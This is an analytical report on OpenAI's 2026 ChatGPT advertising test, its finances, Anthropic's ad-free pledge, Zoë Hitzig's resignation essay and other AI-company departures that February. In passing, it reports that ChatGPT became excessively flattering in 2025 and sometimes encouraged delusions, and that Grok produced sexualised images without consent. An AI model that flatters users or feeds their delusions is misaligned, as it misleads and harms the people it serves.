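In October 2025, OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue after the cost of running models for paying customers (Muppidi, in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*). Its adjusted gross margin for all of 2025 was 33%. The two measures cover different periods and may not count the same costs, but the cost of serving free users probably explains much of the gap.

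Even so, free users did not cause most of the losses. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimated the cost of running models for them at about $2.9 billion, or roughly $3 a person. The estimate is rough, partly because PitchBook assumed 910 million non-paying users, the number The Decoder gave for all weekly users. Research and development cost $19.2 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's revenue. Without the $7.5 billion listed in its accounts as "cost of revenue", the company would still have made an operating loss of about $13.4 billion.

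OpenAI was under pressure to sell advertising mainly because it earned so little from such a large audience. The Information reported that the company had projected $110 billion in revenue from nonpaying users through 2030, an average of $22 billion a year over five years. That total presumably included income from shopping as well as ads.

Little of the advertising revenue would arrive in 2026. OpenAI expected "low billions" from ads that year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). The Information warned that advertising businesses take a long time to build, citing Netflix. Netflix introduced ads in late 2022, and forecasters expected it to earn only $3.26 billion from them in the US in 2026. Dropping the ads in February 2026 would therefore have cost OpenAI fairly little that year, but would have removed much of the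 growth it was promising investors.

OpenAI also expected its subscribers to shift towards a plan with ads. At the start of 2026 it predicted that ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, would grow 36-fold that year to 112 million users, while the ad-free Plus plan would shrink by 80% to 9 million, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go*. At US prices of $20 a month for Plus and $8 for Go, OpenAI would lose about $8.6 billion a year from Plus and gain about $10.5 billion from Go. But Go cost only about $4.40 a month in India, so the gain from Go would be smaller, and OpenAI might need ad revenue to bring in more than it lost from Plus.

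### The ads at launch

The test covered logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go tiers. Ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers, visually separate and labelled as sponsored. The market research company Forrester reported in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* that the first advertisers each had to commit at least $200,000.

OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. If several advertisers were eligible, OpenAI showed the most relevant one first. Advertisers received totals, such as views and clicks, but could not see chats, memories or personal details. OpenAI's launch post, also published in Hungarian as *ChatGPT‑ben megjelenő hirdetések tesztelése* (2026), sets out these rules.

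OpenAI did not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or who its software predicted were under 18. It also kept ads out of conversations about sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. Go subscribers who wanted to avoid ads had to upgrade to a more expensive plan, or return to the Free tier and turn ads off there.

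OpenAI's January announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), had set out five principles for advertising. OpenAI promised that its advertising would always support its mission of making AI benefit everyone, and that ads would not influence answers. It would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. Users could switch off personalisation and delete the data used for ads, and there would always be a way to avoid ads. OpenAI also said that it put users' trust ahead of revenue and did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

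These promises left OpenAI more freedom than they first seem to. The age and topic exclusions applied "during our test" and were not among the principles. The company promised to keep a paid tier without ads, but it did not promise that every existing ad-free tier would stay ad-free. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted that this left room to extend ads to other paying users. The privacy promise applied to advertisers, so OpenAI itself could still use what people told ChatGPT to choose their ads. OpenAI also later changed some of the rules.

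Outsiders also had no good way to check the most important promise, that ads would not influence answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights pointed out that users cannot audit whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted an answer to favour a product, although they can see whether an ad is labelled. The center wanted regulators to require independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model, neither of which was in OpenAI's principles.

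### Did OpenAI have a choice?

OpenAI defended the ads as a way to widen access to AI. Simo wrote that they would let more people use OpenAI's tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". At Davos a few days later, Friar said the company's mission was for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

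This argument has some force. A company that earns money from free users has a reason to give them a better product, and people who kept the ads did get more messages than those who turned them off. But OpenAI set both limits itself, and it had offered a free ChatGPT without ads for three years. The figures don't fit the argument very well either. If PitchBook's estimate is roughly right, serving free users would have to cost more than seven times as much to use up $22 billion a year. Much of the income would probably go towards training new models and other expansion.

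Pressure from investors and competitors explains the decision more convincingly. OpenAI was trying to raise up to $100 billion, and The Information observed that the ad announcement gave it good news for investors after months of talk about Google catching up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the ads to a wider effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing.

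Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot app, according to Goldman. But it could wait, because its existing advertising business brought in $265 billion a year and it was already placing ads in the AI summaries on its search pages. Microsoft already supported ads in its Copilot chatbot. OpenAI had no older business to fund a free chatbot, and it risked leaving the market to Google if it stayed out of advertising.

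How much choice OpenAI had about selling ads depends on whether it had to spend so much. In November 2025 Friar said the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. The accounts make that hard to believe without deep cuts to research, but her remark means OpenAI regarded the losses as a choice. Altman defended that choice by arguing that too little computing power was a bigger and more likely danger than too much. If OpenAI had cut its research budget, it might have lost its lead, and then its subscribers. The ads were therefore close to necessary for the plan OpenAI had shown investors, but it could have chosen a less expensive one.

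### Anthropic's ad-free alternative

On 4 February 2026, five days before the test began, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude. It also released four commercials mocking ads in chatbots and planned to show two of them during the Super Bowl that Sunday, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). In one, a man asks an AI therapist about communicating with his mother and gets some bland advice, then an ad for a dating app that connects users with older women (Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026)).

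Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" because it showed ads inside answers, which OpenAI had promised never to allow. He wrote that OpenAI's users would reject such ads, in a reply reproduced in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*. He was right that the commercial did not depict the product OpenAI had announced. But OpenAI did intend to choose ads based on what a person was discussing, which *Sam Altman got exceptionally testy over Claude Super Bowl ads* described as the campaign's central allegation.

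Anthropic made a more careful written case in *Claude is a space to think*, arguing that people reveal more to a chatbot than to a search engine, often about deeply personal matters. It gave the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into possible causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for a sale. Anthropic thought that even separate, labelled ads would reward a company for keeping people in the app longer, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also warned that advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it. OpenAI had promised not to optimise for time spent, but Anthropic argued that ads would make such a promise more expensive to keep.

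Anthropic's pledge also suited its business. Corporate customers provided about 80% of its revenue, Smith reported, so it gave up little by refusing to show ads to consumers and gained a selling point against its largest rival. It left open the possibility of changing the policy, promising to be transparent about its reasons "should we need to revisit this approach".

Altman replied that OpenAI had a "differently-shaped problem". More Texans used ChatGPT for free, he wrote, than people in the whole United States used Claude, and Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people". The second claim was unfair, since Claude also had a free tier and its subscriptions cost about as much as ChatGPT's. But he was right about the difference in scale. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached roughly $9 billion, against more than $20 billion for OpenAI, according to RTÉ, and it had far fewer free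 users to support. Anthropic had shown that a leading AI company could grow quickly without ads, but it had not done so while serving 900 million people, most of whom paid nothing.

By a rough calculation, if one more in every hundred ChatGPT users had subscribed to Plus, OpenAI would have gained about 9 million subscribers and $2.2 billion a year, comparable to the "low billions" it expected from ads in 2026. It might have managed that with a better paid product or tighter limits on the free one, though tighter limits would have undercut its promise of wider access. Replacing $22 billion a year would have taken about 92 million more Plus subscribers, raising the share of users who paid from 5% to about 15%. OpenAI expected that share to reach only 8.5% by 2030.

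The other way to copy Anthropic was to sell more to businesses, which OpenAI already planned to do. It forecast that revenue from ChatGPT Enterprise and other business sales would rise from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2030, so replacing the ads would have required business revenue beyond that. OpenAI could probably have done without ads for a year or two, but over the longer term it would have had to scale back its spending or persuade investors to cover even larger losses.

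## Zoë Hitzig's resignation and her case against ChatGPT advertising

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on Monday 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing ads (Munim, 2026). Two days later The New York Times published her explanation, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She doubted that OpenAI would keep its own rules about ads once it depended on the money, but she did not ask it to give up advertising altogether.

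Hitzig is an economist and a poet. According to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Zoë Hitzig*, she studied mathematics at Harvard, finished a doctorate in economics there in 2023 and was a junior fellow of its Society of Fellows until 2026. Fogo Island Arts' *Zoë Hitzig* lists two books of her poems, *Mezzanine* (2020) and *Not Us Now* (2024). Much of her research concerns privacy. *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, one of her papers, describes an auction that protects certain bidders by delaying the auctioneer's questions to them.

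Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI working on how the company built and priced its models and on its early safety policies, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She also co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), so she knew a good deal about what people type into the product. Weeks before she left, she gave an interview, released as The Intelligence Horizon's *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here’s What She Told Us Weeks Before*, in which she discussed where the interests of AI companies and their users diverge, and the surprisingly large share of medical questions that people ask ChatGPT.

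### The argument of the essay

Hitzig wrote that she did not think ads were "immoral or unethical", and that they could be an important source of revenue for a technology that is expensive to run (Tangermann, in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*). Because she had already acknowledged the expense, OpenAI could not answer her just by pointing to its costs. Her position also differed from that of Anthropic, which had objected even to separate, labelled ads.

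Hitzig wrote that ChatGPT's users had, over several years, "generated an archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they believed the chatbot had no ulterior agenda. They had told it about their illnesses, their relationships and their beliefs about God. She argued that ads built on that archive could manipulate people "in ways we don’t have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

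A search query can reveal that someone wants a loan. Conversations with a chatbot may also reveal that the person is ashamed of being in debt, is hiding it from a partner and panics about it late at night. A system that used all of this to choose ads could offer an expensive loan when the person was least able to refuse it, and nobody outside the company would know why the ad had appeared.

When Hitzig wrote, OpenAI was already using part of the archive to choose ads, which it matched partly to past chats. The company had promised only to keep conversations private from advertisers, so Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* was too generous in describing the promise as a firewall between people's conversations and the ads they see. OpenAI's launch post left open whether a past chat about an illness could help select an ad in a later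 chat about travel. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubted that ChatGPT could reliably recognise sensitive topics among the billions of highly personal questions it receives each day.

Hitzig nevertheless expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She worried about later versions because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* added that OpenAI was expected to go public later in the year, which would increase the pressure to grow revenue quickly.

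Some invented numbers show how such an engine could work. If looser targeting raised ad revenue by 10% but led angry users to cancel subscriptions worth $500 million a year, the change wouldn't be worth making while ads earned $2 billion a year, because it would add only $200 million. Once ads earned $20 billion, it would add $2 billion, and keeping the old rule would cost OpenAI $1.5 billion a year. The company could then drop the rule even if nobody there had lied about it in February. But the example assumes that the subscription losses stay the same as ad revenue grows. If OpenAI also had many more subscribers by then, keeping the rule might still be more profitable.

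Hitzig also thought OpenAI might already be backing away from some of its principles, Gizmodo reported. The company said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Yet in 2025 the chatbot had become excessively flattering and had sometimes encouraged delusions, and critics suspected that the flattery kept people coming back. If they were right, that is a reason to distrust the company's statement, but a weaker reason to blame advertising, because ChatGPT had no ads in 2025. A company that wants more users and subscribers also gains from a flattering chatbot, so removing ads would remove only part of the incentive.

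### Does Facebook's history carry over?

Hitzig used Facebook to show how an advertising business can lead a company to abandon its promises. In its early years, Facebook promised users that they would control their data and could vote on its policies, but neither promise lasted. She cited the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the company's privacy practices.

The details of Facebook's history help her case. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission charged, among other things, that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2026. Facebook also let users vote on policy changes, but the results bound the company only if 30% of users took part. It abolished the votes in 2012 after a final ballot in which most voters wanted to keep them but turnout fell far short of 30%.

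Still, Facebook is a single example, and advertising was not the only cause. Some of the commission's charges concerned data that Facebook gave to outside apps, and those apps helped Facebook grow whether or not they sold ads. Facebook also earned nearly all its money from advertising, while OpenAI had a large subscription business that it could damage by losing people's trust. Leaving Facebook also meant leaving friends behind, whereas someone who distrusts ChatGPT can ask Claude or Gemini the same question, although saved memories and old chats make switching less convenient.

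In *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* (Heath, 2026), Fidji Simo said that ChatGPT's ads would instead look much more like Google's, which respond to what a person is trying to find. Simo had announced the ads for OpenAI and had earlier helped build Facebook's ad business. She also expected ads to remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever". Heath published the interview on the same day as Hitzig's essay but had recorded it the previous Friday, so Simo was not replying to her.

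Simo's comparison is only partly reassuring. OpenAI's use of past chats already went beyond what a person was looking for at that moment. Google is not a very reassuring precedent either, because its search ads had grown noticeably more intrusive over the years, according to The Decoder. Even a minority of revenue can be a lot of money. If OpenAI earned $100 billion a year and a fifth came from ads, its managers would have $20 billion to protect. The Facebook comparison therefore makes Hitzig's fear plausible, but it can't establish how likely OpenAI is to repeat what Facebook did.

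### What the argument predicts

Hitzig's claim was about future incentives, so later events can support or undermine it. She expected OpenAI to follow its rules at first, then weaken them as it came to rely on ad revenue. She did not allege bad faith, which a breach on the first day would have been evidence of. The table applies her reasoning to each of OpenAI's main promises.

| What OpenAI promised | Change that would fit Hitzig's argument | Can outsiders check? |
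|---|---|---|
| Ads are labelled and separate from answers | Ads become harder to tell from answers | Yes, by using ChatGPT |
| Ads do not influence answers | Answers start to favour advertisers | Barely, without access to training and internal tests |
| Advertisers cannot see conversations | Advertisers get more detailed data, or finer targeting | Partly, from privacy policies and advertisers' tools |
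| Users control personalisation and can avoid ads | Defaults favour data use, or avoiding ads costs more | Yes, from settings and prices |
| No ads for under-18s or near sensitive topics during the test | OpenAI narrows the exclusions | Partly, through repeated trials |
| No optimising for time spent | Teams start to work towards longer or more frequent use | Barely, without internal targets |

A clean record in public would therefore be stronger evidence about labels than about answers.

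Simo did describe one test that users can run. She said the model would receive no information about an ad on the screen unless the user asked about it, and would then give a neutral assessment, even if that meant calling an advertiser's product "not really good". She acknowledged that some brands would hate this. OpenAI would be doing what Hitzig feared if it softened these assessments after advertisers complained. Losing advertisers by refusing to soften them would be good evidence against her.

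A change to the ads supports Hitzig's prediction only if it weakens one of the promises. OpenAI said from the start that it would add formats and ways of buying ads, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that getting them right would take iteration, according to AIChief. In September 2026 the company began testing a new format, Sponsored Agents, which lets people who click on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*).

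OpenAI could also weaken its protections without breaking any promise. *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of OpenAI's launch post, listed what "will always remain true" about the ads, but the exclusions for teenagers and sensitive topics were again missing from the list. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC offered a cynic's reading of the promise of choice and control, in which OpenAI would provide settings but let "dark patterns and the default do the work". Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Under that reading, OpenAI could keep its promise while most people's chats kept shaping their ads.

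Hitzig's prediction is hard to disprove because "subsequent iterations" has no deadline. If the rules survive for a year, a supporter can say that the pressure hasn't built up yet. The fairest test would come after ads had become a large business, when keeping a rule meant giving up a lot of money. If OpenAI kept or tightened its rules then, Hitzig's argument would look much weaker.

### Her alternatives

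Hitzig rejected the common argument that ads are the only way to give AI to people who can't pay for it. She called this a "false choice" and proposed three ways to keep the tools widely available while limiting a company's reasons to profile and manipulate people.

One alternative to advertising was cross-subsidy, in which profits from one service or group of customers cover the losses on another. The Decoder described the paying group as business customers, but SiliconANGLE reported a broader idea that could include other services. If businesses paid for free users, OpenAI would gain no advertising revenue from profiling those users. But it would have a new reason to neglect them, because they would bring in no money and each answer would add to its costs. A subsidy would therefore probably need a guaranteed minimum level of free service.

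It would also have been hard to afford in 2026, because serving free users probably cost more than OpenAI had earned from business sales in 2025. If those sales grew as the company forecast, the same cost would be about 4% of them by 2030, but replacing the revenue OpenAI expected from free users in an average year would take nearly a third of them. If OpenAI raised business prices to cover this, customers could move to Anthropic, which had far fewer free users to support. A surcharge on every AI company would avoid that problem but would require a law.

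Hitzig's second proposal would let OpenAI keep the ads but put its use of personal data under binding, independent oversight, "not a blog post of principles". For example, the overseer could forbid OpenAI to use conversations about debt to choose ads, however profitable that might be. OpenAI would lose the revenue from whatever the overseer refused and would have to wait for its decisions before launching new features. These limits are deliberate, because they would stop the company from relaxing a rule whenever it became expensive.

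Gizmodo objected that Meta, Facebook's parent, had created an Oversight Board and then "routinely ignored and flouted it". That board mainly reviews decisions about what people may post, so its record is an imperfect guide to how a regulator of advertising data would fare. Still, an overseer would change very little if OpenAI appointed it and could ignore it. The company would have a stronger incentive to comply if the overseer could inspect the ad system, publish its findings and impose penalties.

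Her last proposal was to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative "with a legal duty to act in users’ interests". According to The Decoder, she had a Swiss model in mind. OpenAI would then need permission to use the archive from the trust or cooperative, which could refuse or set conditions. This would change the company's incentives more than either of the other proposals, because OpenAI could no longer relax the rules on its own.

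It would probably also be the most expensive and the least likely to happen. OpenAI uses past chats to make ChatGPT remember people, so every memory feature might need the trust's agreement. SiliconANGLE called the idea "perhaps wishful thinking". Facebook's failed votes also suggest that hundreds of millions of people may not take part in governing their own data. A trust that controlled only stored chats would do little about ads matched to a person's current conversation.

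OpenAI had little reason to adopt any of these ideas voluntarily, because each would cost it money or reduce its control. Hitzig's resignation did not make refusing them more expensive. She seems to have recognised that outside pressure was necessary. In an interview with the BBC's *Newsnight*, quoted by GMX, she said there was "still time to set up the social institutions, the forms of regulation" that could govern the technology.

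### OpenAI's reply and the case for ads

OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNN's (2026) request for comment on the day the essay appeared. GMX reported that a spokesperson later answered Hitzig's criticisms by saying the company's pursuit of advertising was "always in support of" its mission and of making AI more accessible. This reply repeated, almost word for word, the first of the principles OpenAI had published in January. It didn't address Hitzig's claim that OpenAI would find those principles harder to keep as advertising revenue grew.

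OpenAI had made a more relevant argument when it announced the ads, writing that building its ad system around the principles from the beginning would let it "align our incentives with what people want from ChatGPT". This is partly right. OpenAI and its users both benefit when ads are useful, since irrelevant or intrusive ads annoy people and earn little. But their interests diverge when an ad works by exploiting someone's anxiety. OpenAI would earn money from that ad too, and the person might never complain about it.

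A stronger defence of advertising is that it widens access. During the dispute with Anthropic, Altman had written that everyone deserved to use AI and that "access creates agency". A subscription that seems cheap in California can be unaffordable in much of the world. If OpenAI had dropped ads and tightened the limits on free use instead, poorer people would certainly have lost some access, to prevent a harm that might never occur.

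Hitzig agreed that access mattered, so she wrote that the real question was "not ads or no ads". The need to pay for free access may justify ads, but not every way of targeting them. OpenAI could match ads only to the current conversation and still earn something from free users, though probably less. OpenAI chooses ads using the chats of people who can't afford an ad-free plan, so if the ads became manipulative, they would mostly harm the people Altman wanted to help.

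Many users may not mind the ads. Gizmodo cited a Forrester survey in which 83% of respondents said they would keep using free ChatGPT despite them. People's predictions about their own behaviour are unreliable, and people who accept labelled ads may not accept broken promises. If the figure is roughly right, it hurts Hitzig's chances of changing OpenAI's policy more than it hurts her argument, because a company that expects few people to leave risks less by loosening its rules.

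Some critics thought she had been too kind to OpenAI. Windows Central's *ChatGPT is becoming a tool for "manipulating users"* called her "sadly naïve" for hoping that the company still had principles. Her argument doesn't depend on that hope, because even well-meaning executives would face the same investors and revenue targets.

### What she did next

After the essay, Hitzig widened her case on *Newsnight* from advertising to people's dependence on chatbots, saying there were early signs that it could "reinforce certain kinds of delusions". She argued that it was dangerous to build a business that profits from these new relationships before anyone understands them. In late February she discussed ads and incentives again on *Do Ads Ruin AI Search Results?*, a radio programme from GBH in Boston.

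In April she spoke at Harvard about a different danger, that AI systems can absorb the practical knowledge workers and communities have built up through experience, which could concentrate both information and power, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI and the Concentration of Power*. Her proposal for a data trust fits this concern because it would take control of a very large store of information away from the company that collected it.

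On 11 March, a month after Hitzig resigned, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had hired her for its new Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of powerful AI on society. Anthropic announced that she would connect its economic research to the training and development of its models. She is also due to become an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins.

The move gave Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, a researcher who knew how OpenAI priced its models. That was a real loss, though a small one for a company of OpenAI's size. It also made Hitzig easier to dismiss, because she now worked for a company that was using its refusal to run ads to win customers. Nothing in the public record suggests that she had the job in mind when she resigned, and taking it doesn't change the strength of her argument, which would also apply to Anthropic if the company reconsidered its pledge.

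## The other February departures and the commentary of February and March 2026

By the time Hitzig's essay appeared on 11 February, a safety researcher at Anthropic and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had announced that they were leaving, and The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive. The same day, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had broken up a team devoted to its mission. Many journalists presented these events as one story about safety experts walking out in alarm.

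A company has reason to change course if people keep leaving over the same decision, but much less if they leave for unrelated reasons, such as being bored, wanting to write or being forced out. The table sorts the events by the reasons people gave in public.

| Who | What happened | Reason given in public | A protest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Resigned; last day 9 February | The difficulty of living by one's values, and a wish to write | Partly, but he asked for nothing |
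| Tony Wu, xAI | Resigned around 10 February | A new chapter | No |
| Jimmy Ba, xAI | Resigned on 10 February | Time to rethink "the big picture" | No |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | OpenAI fired her in early January | OpenAI alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies | No, though she had opposed a planned product |
| Mission alignment team, OpenAI | OpenAI moved its seven members to other teams | Its leader said the research was "wrapping up" | No, and nobody resigned |

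### Sharma's letter

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and left on the same day as Hitzig. His farewell letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, became known for the sentence "The world is in peril." Sharma wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a set of connected crises. Many people nevertheless took the sentence as a warning that AI had become more dangerous.

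He was mostly warm about Anthropic. He praised his colleagues' kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions, and wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there. His main criticism was that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and throughout society.

The Decoder presented the letter as a warning about declining values at Anthropic, and compared Sharma's exit to those of researchers who thought OpenAI was becoming less cautious in pursuit of revenue. That reading goes further than the letter, which doesn't say that Anthropic had become worse or name any decision Sharma opposed.

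One of Sharma's footnotes makes the milder reading less certain. He had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, including one called "Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability". He wrote that he would like to share them but confidentiality agreements prevented it. Outsiders can't tell whether the documents describe a serious dispute or only the ordinary strain of working at a fast-growing company. OpenAI had abandoned its exit terms in 2024 after Vox reported them. Anthropic faced no such disclosure, so it had no specific allegation to answer.

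Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's research, and that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. His departure was still something of a loss. He had studied why chatbots flatter people, helped put defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into use, and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. But he asked Anthropic for nothing, and then began what he called a period of silence, intending to explore a poetry degree. Anthropic could not have offered him any concession, just as Google could not have offered one to Samy Bengio in 2021.

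### xAI's founders

Wu and Ba announced their exits within 24 hours of each other. Wu wrote that it was "time for my next chapter". Ba had led research and safety at xAI, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). That role probably explains why some people counted him among the worried safety experts, but he thanked Musk and predicted "an age of 100x productivity with the right tools". Neither man publicly criticised the company.

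They may not have chosen to leave, either. Musk wrote that he had reorganised xAI to speed up its growth, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". xAI was merging with SpaceX, his rocket company, and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks. Some of those who left gave reasons unrelated to safety. Vahid Kazemi wrote that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring", according to The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* Another wanted to use AI to accelerate science, and a third was starting an infrastructure company with former colleagues.

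Former employees who spoke anonymously were much harsher. One told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Another said many people had grown disillusioned with the sexual content produced by the company's chatbot, Grok, and with its lack of safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. A source also said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and had pushed for a less restricted model. These complaints were plausible because Grok had recently spent weeks producing sexualised images of women and children without their consent.

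They were also more specific than anything in Sharma's letter and concerned what xAI was already doing. But they don't establish why Wu or Ba left, or how many of the others agreed. The Decoder also reported frustration that Grok had failed to catch up with its rivals. Someone who leaves for that reason wants the company to move faster, and a manager who tried to satisfy them might well make the safety problem worse.

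### A firing and a reorganisation at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister in early January, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Her case became part of the February story only because The Wall Street Journal reported it on 10 February. In that report, part of which The Currency reproduced, she called the allegation "absolutely false".

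Tech Brew reported that Beiermeister had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotic conversations, and had raised concerns about OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. Futurism's Landymore called the affair "shady", but the public evidence doesn't establish which account is true. In Hirschman's terms, Beiermeister had used voice, and the company then ended her employment. If her colleagues suspect that she lost her job for objecting, they will probably be more cautious about objecting themselves, even if that suspicion is wrong.

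Nobody resigned when OpenAI dissolved its mission alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven members had moved to other teams in the preceding weeks. Ropek (2026), *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team, which focused on ‘safe’ and ‘trustworthy’ AI development*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the reassignments. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" to study how AI will change the world.

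The team's work included explaining the mission to employees and the public and checking that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with it, according to Data Phoenix. Those checks may have continued elsewhere in the company, but this was the third such team OpenAI had dissolved in less than two years, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Achiam took a new post at OpenAI but had left by August, as had the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

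### Was it a wave?

Tech Brew acknowledged that the reasons for the departures varied, but identified a common thread of key safety staff leaving "over ethical concerns". That description fits Hitzig well, Sharma partly, and neither xAI founder.

Manthorpe (2026) was more sceptical in a Sky News article of 13 February, *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, concluding that the moves had little in common. Henry Shevlin, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, told him that part of the wave was "illusory", because people noticed more clusters now that departures from AI companies had become more newsworthy.

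Ordinary staff turnover supports Shevlin's point. According to SignalFire's 2025 figures, OpenAI had kept about two-thirds of the people it hired over two years, which suggests that roughly a sixth left each year. At that rate, a company with 3,000 employees would lose about ten people in a normal week. Most would leave without any public explanation, but one or two striking farewells across three companies are enough to produce a week like the one in February.

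The timing also had separate causes. Hitzig left on the day the ad test began, xAI was reorganising during a merger, and the Journal happened to publish its report on Beiermeister a month after she lost her job.

Shevlin did think, however, that arguments about the proper uses of AI were becoming more heated inside companies, and that this might be leading more employees to leave over their concerns. Testing that would require counting resignations on principle over several years and comparing them with the total number of employees. None of the February coverage included such a count.

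Resignations give employees more leverage if they are connected, because when people leave for unrelated reasons, there is no single policy managers could change to keep the next person from leaving. Managers also usually know more than reporters about why people left, so newspaper stories about a wave of resignations are unlikely to worry them much if they know the departures are unrelated.

Some employees who stayed were also worried. Hieu Pham, who worked at OpenAI, wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". But Axios' *AI+* (2026), which quoted him, added that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without great harm to society. Pham was warning about AI in general, not demanding that OpenAI change a policy. Neither his worry nor his colleagues' optimism gave the company a reason to expect a mass departure over advertising.

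### Would customers care?

Gizmodo agreed with Hitzig's warning but doubted that anyone was listening. It blamed "privacy nihilism", the feeling after two decades of social media that there is little point in trying to protect personal data. It cited the Forrester survey, in which most people said they would keep using free ChatGPT with ads, and the poor reception of Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial. AdWeek had found that the commercial ranked in the bottom 3% of that year's ads for likability, and that the main public response was confusion.

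The commercial's failure is weak evidence that people would accept ads in ChatGPT, and the survey is more relevant. A viewer can dislike a confusing commercial and also dislike what it mocks. The game was also the day before OpenAI began testing ads, so hardly anyone watching had seen one in ChatGPT.

Gizmodo also considered only the general public. Business customers are fewer, pay more and may have stricter rules about data. On 12 February, Axios published figures from the corporate card company Ramp showing that the share of its business customers paying for Anthropic's products rose from 17% to 20% in January, while OpenAI's share fell from 37% to 36%. Ramp's roughly 50,000 customers tend to adopt technology early, so they don't represent business as a whole.

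These figures predate both the ad test and the resignations and provide a useful baseline. Anthropic was already gaining business customers, helped by a popular coding product, so further gains in February would not by themselves show that Hitzig had persuaded anyone. About 79% of Anthropic's customers in the data also paid OpenAI, so most were adding a second supplier rather than abandoning the first. Because they already used an alternative, they could later shift spending away from OpenAI fairly easily.

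If Gizmodo was right that consumers are indifferent, AI companies would also face less pressure from politicians, who would have less reason to write rules that few voters want, and from investors, who would have less reason to fear a boycott.

### Investors and the coming share listings

CNN noted that the departures came as OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to go public. It said that going public could speed up the companies' growth but would also invite "intense scrutiny" of how they operated.

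An employee who leaves with evidence of an undisclosed safety problem can do more harm to a company that is preparing to list its shares, because the problem can lead to lawsuits if the share price later falls. But Hitzig had warned about what advertising might lead to, without alleging that OpenAI had concealed anything. OpenAI also had to convince shareholders that it could earn money from hundreds of millions of free users, so the prospect of a listing probably gave it more reason to continue with the ads than to drop them.

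Dimitri Zabelin, who covers AI at the research firm PitchBook, told Hannah Pedone for a MarketWatch article that investors were not worried enough about AI safety to change where they put their money. He thought this could change if regulation seriously reduced AI companies' returns, or if the companies lost enough technical staff to make their models work less well, which could then "be reflected in investment flows and subsequent valuations". Low (2026) reposted the article in *More Senior AI Firm Staff Are Resigning, Issuing Warnings About Risks*.

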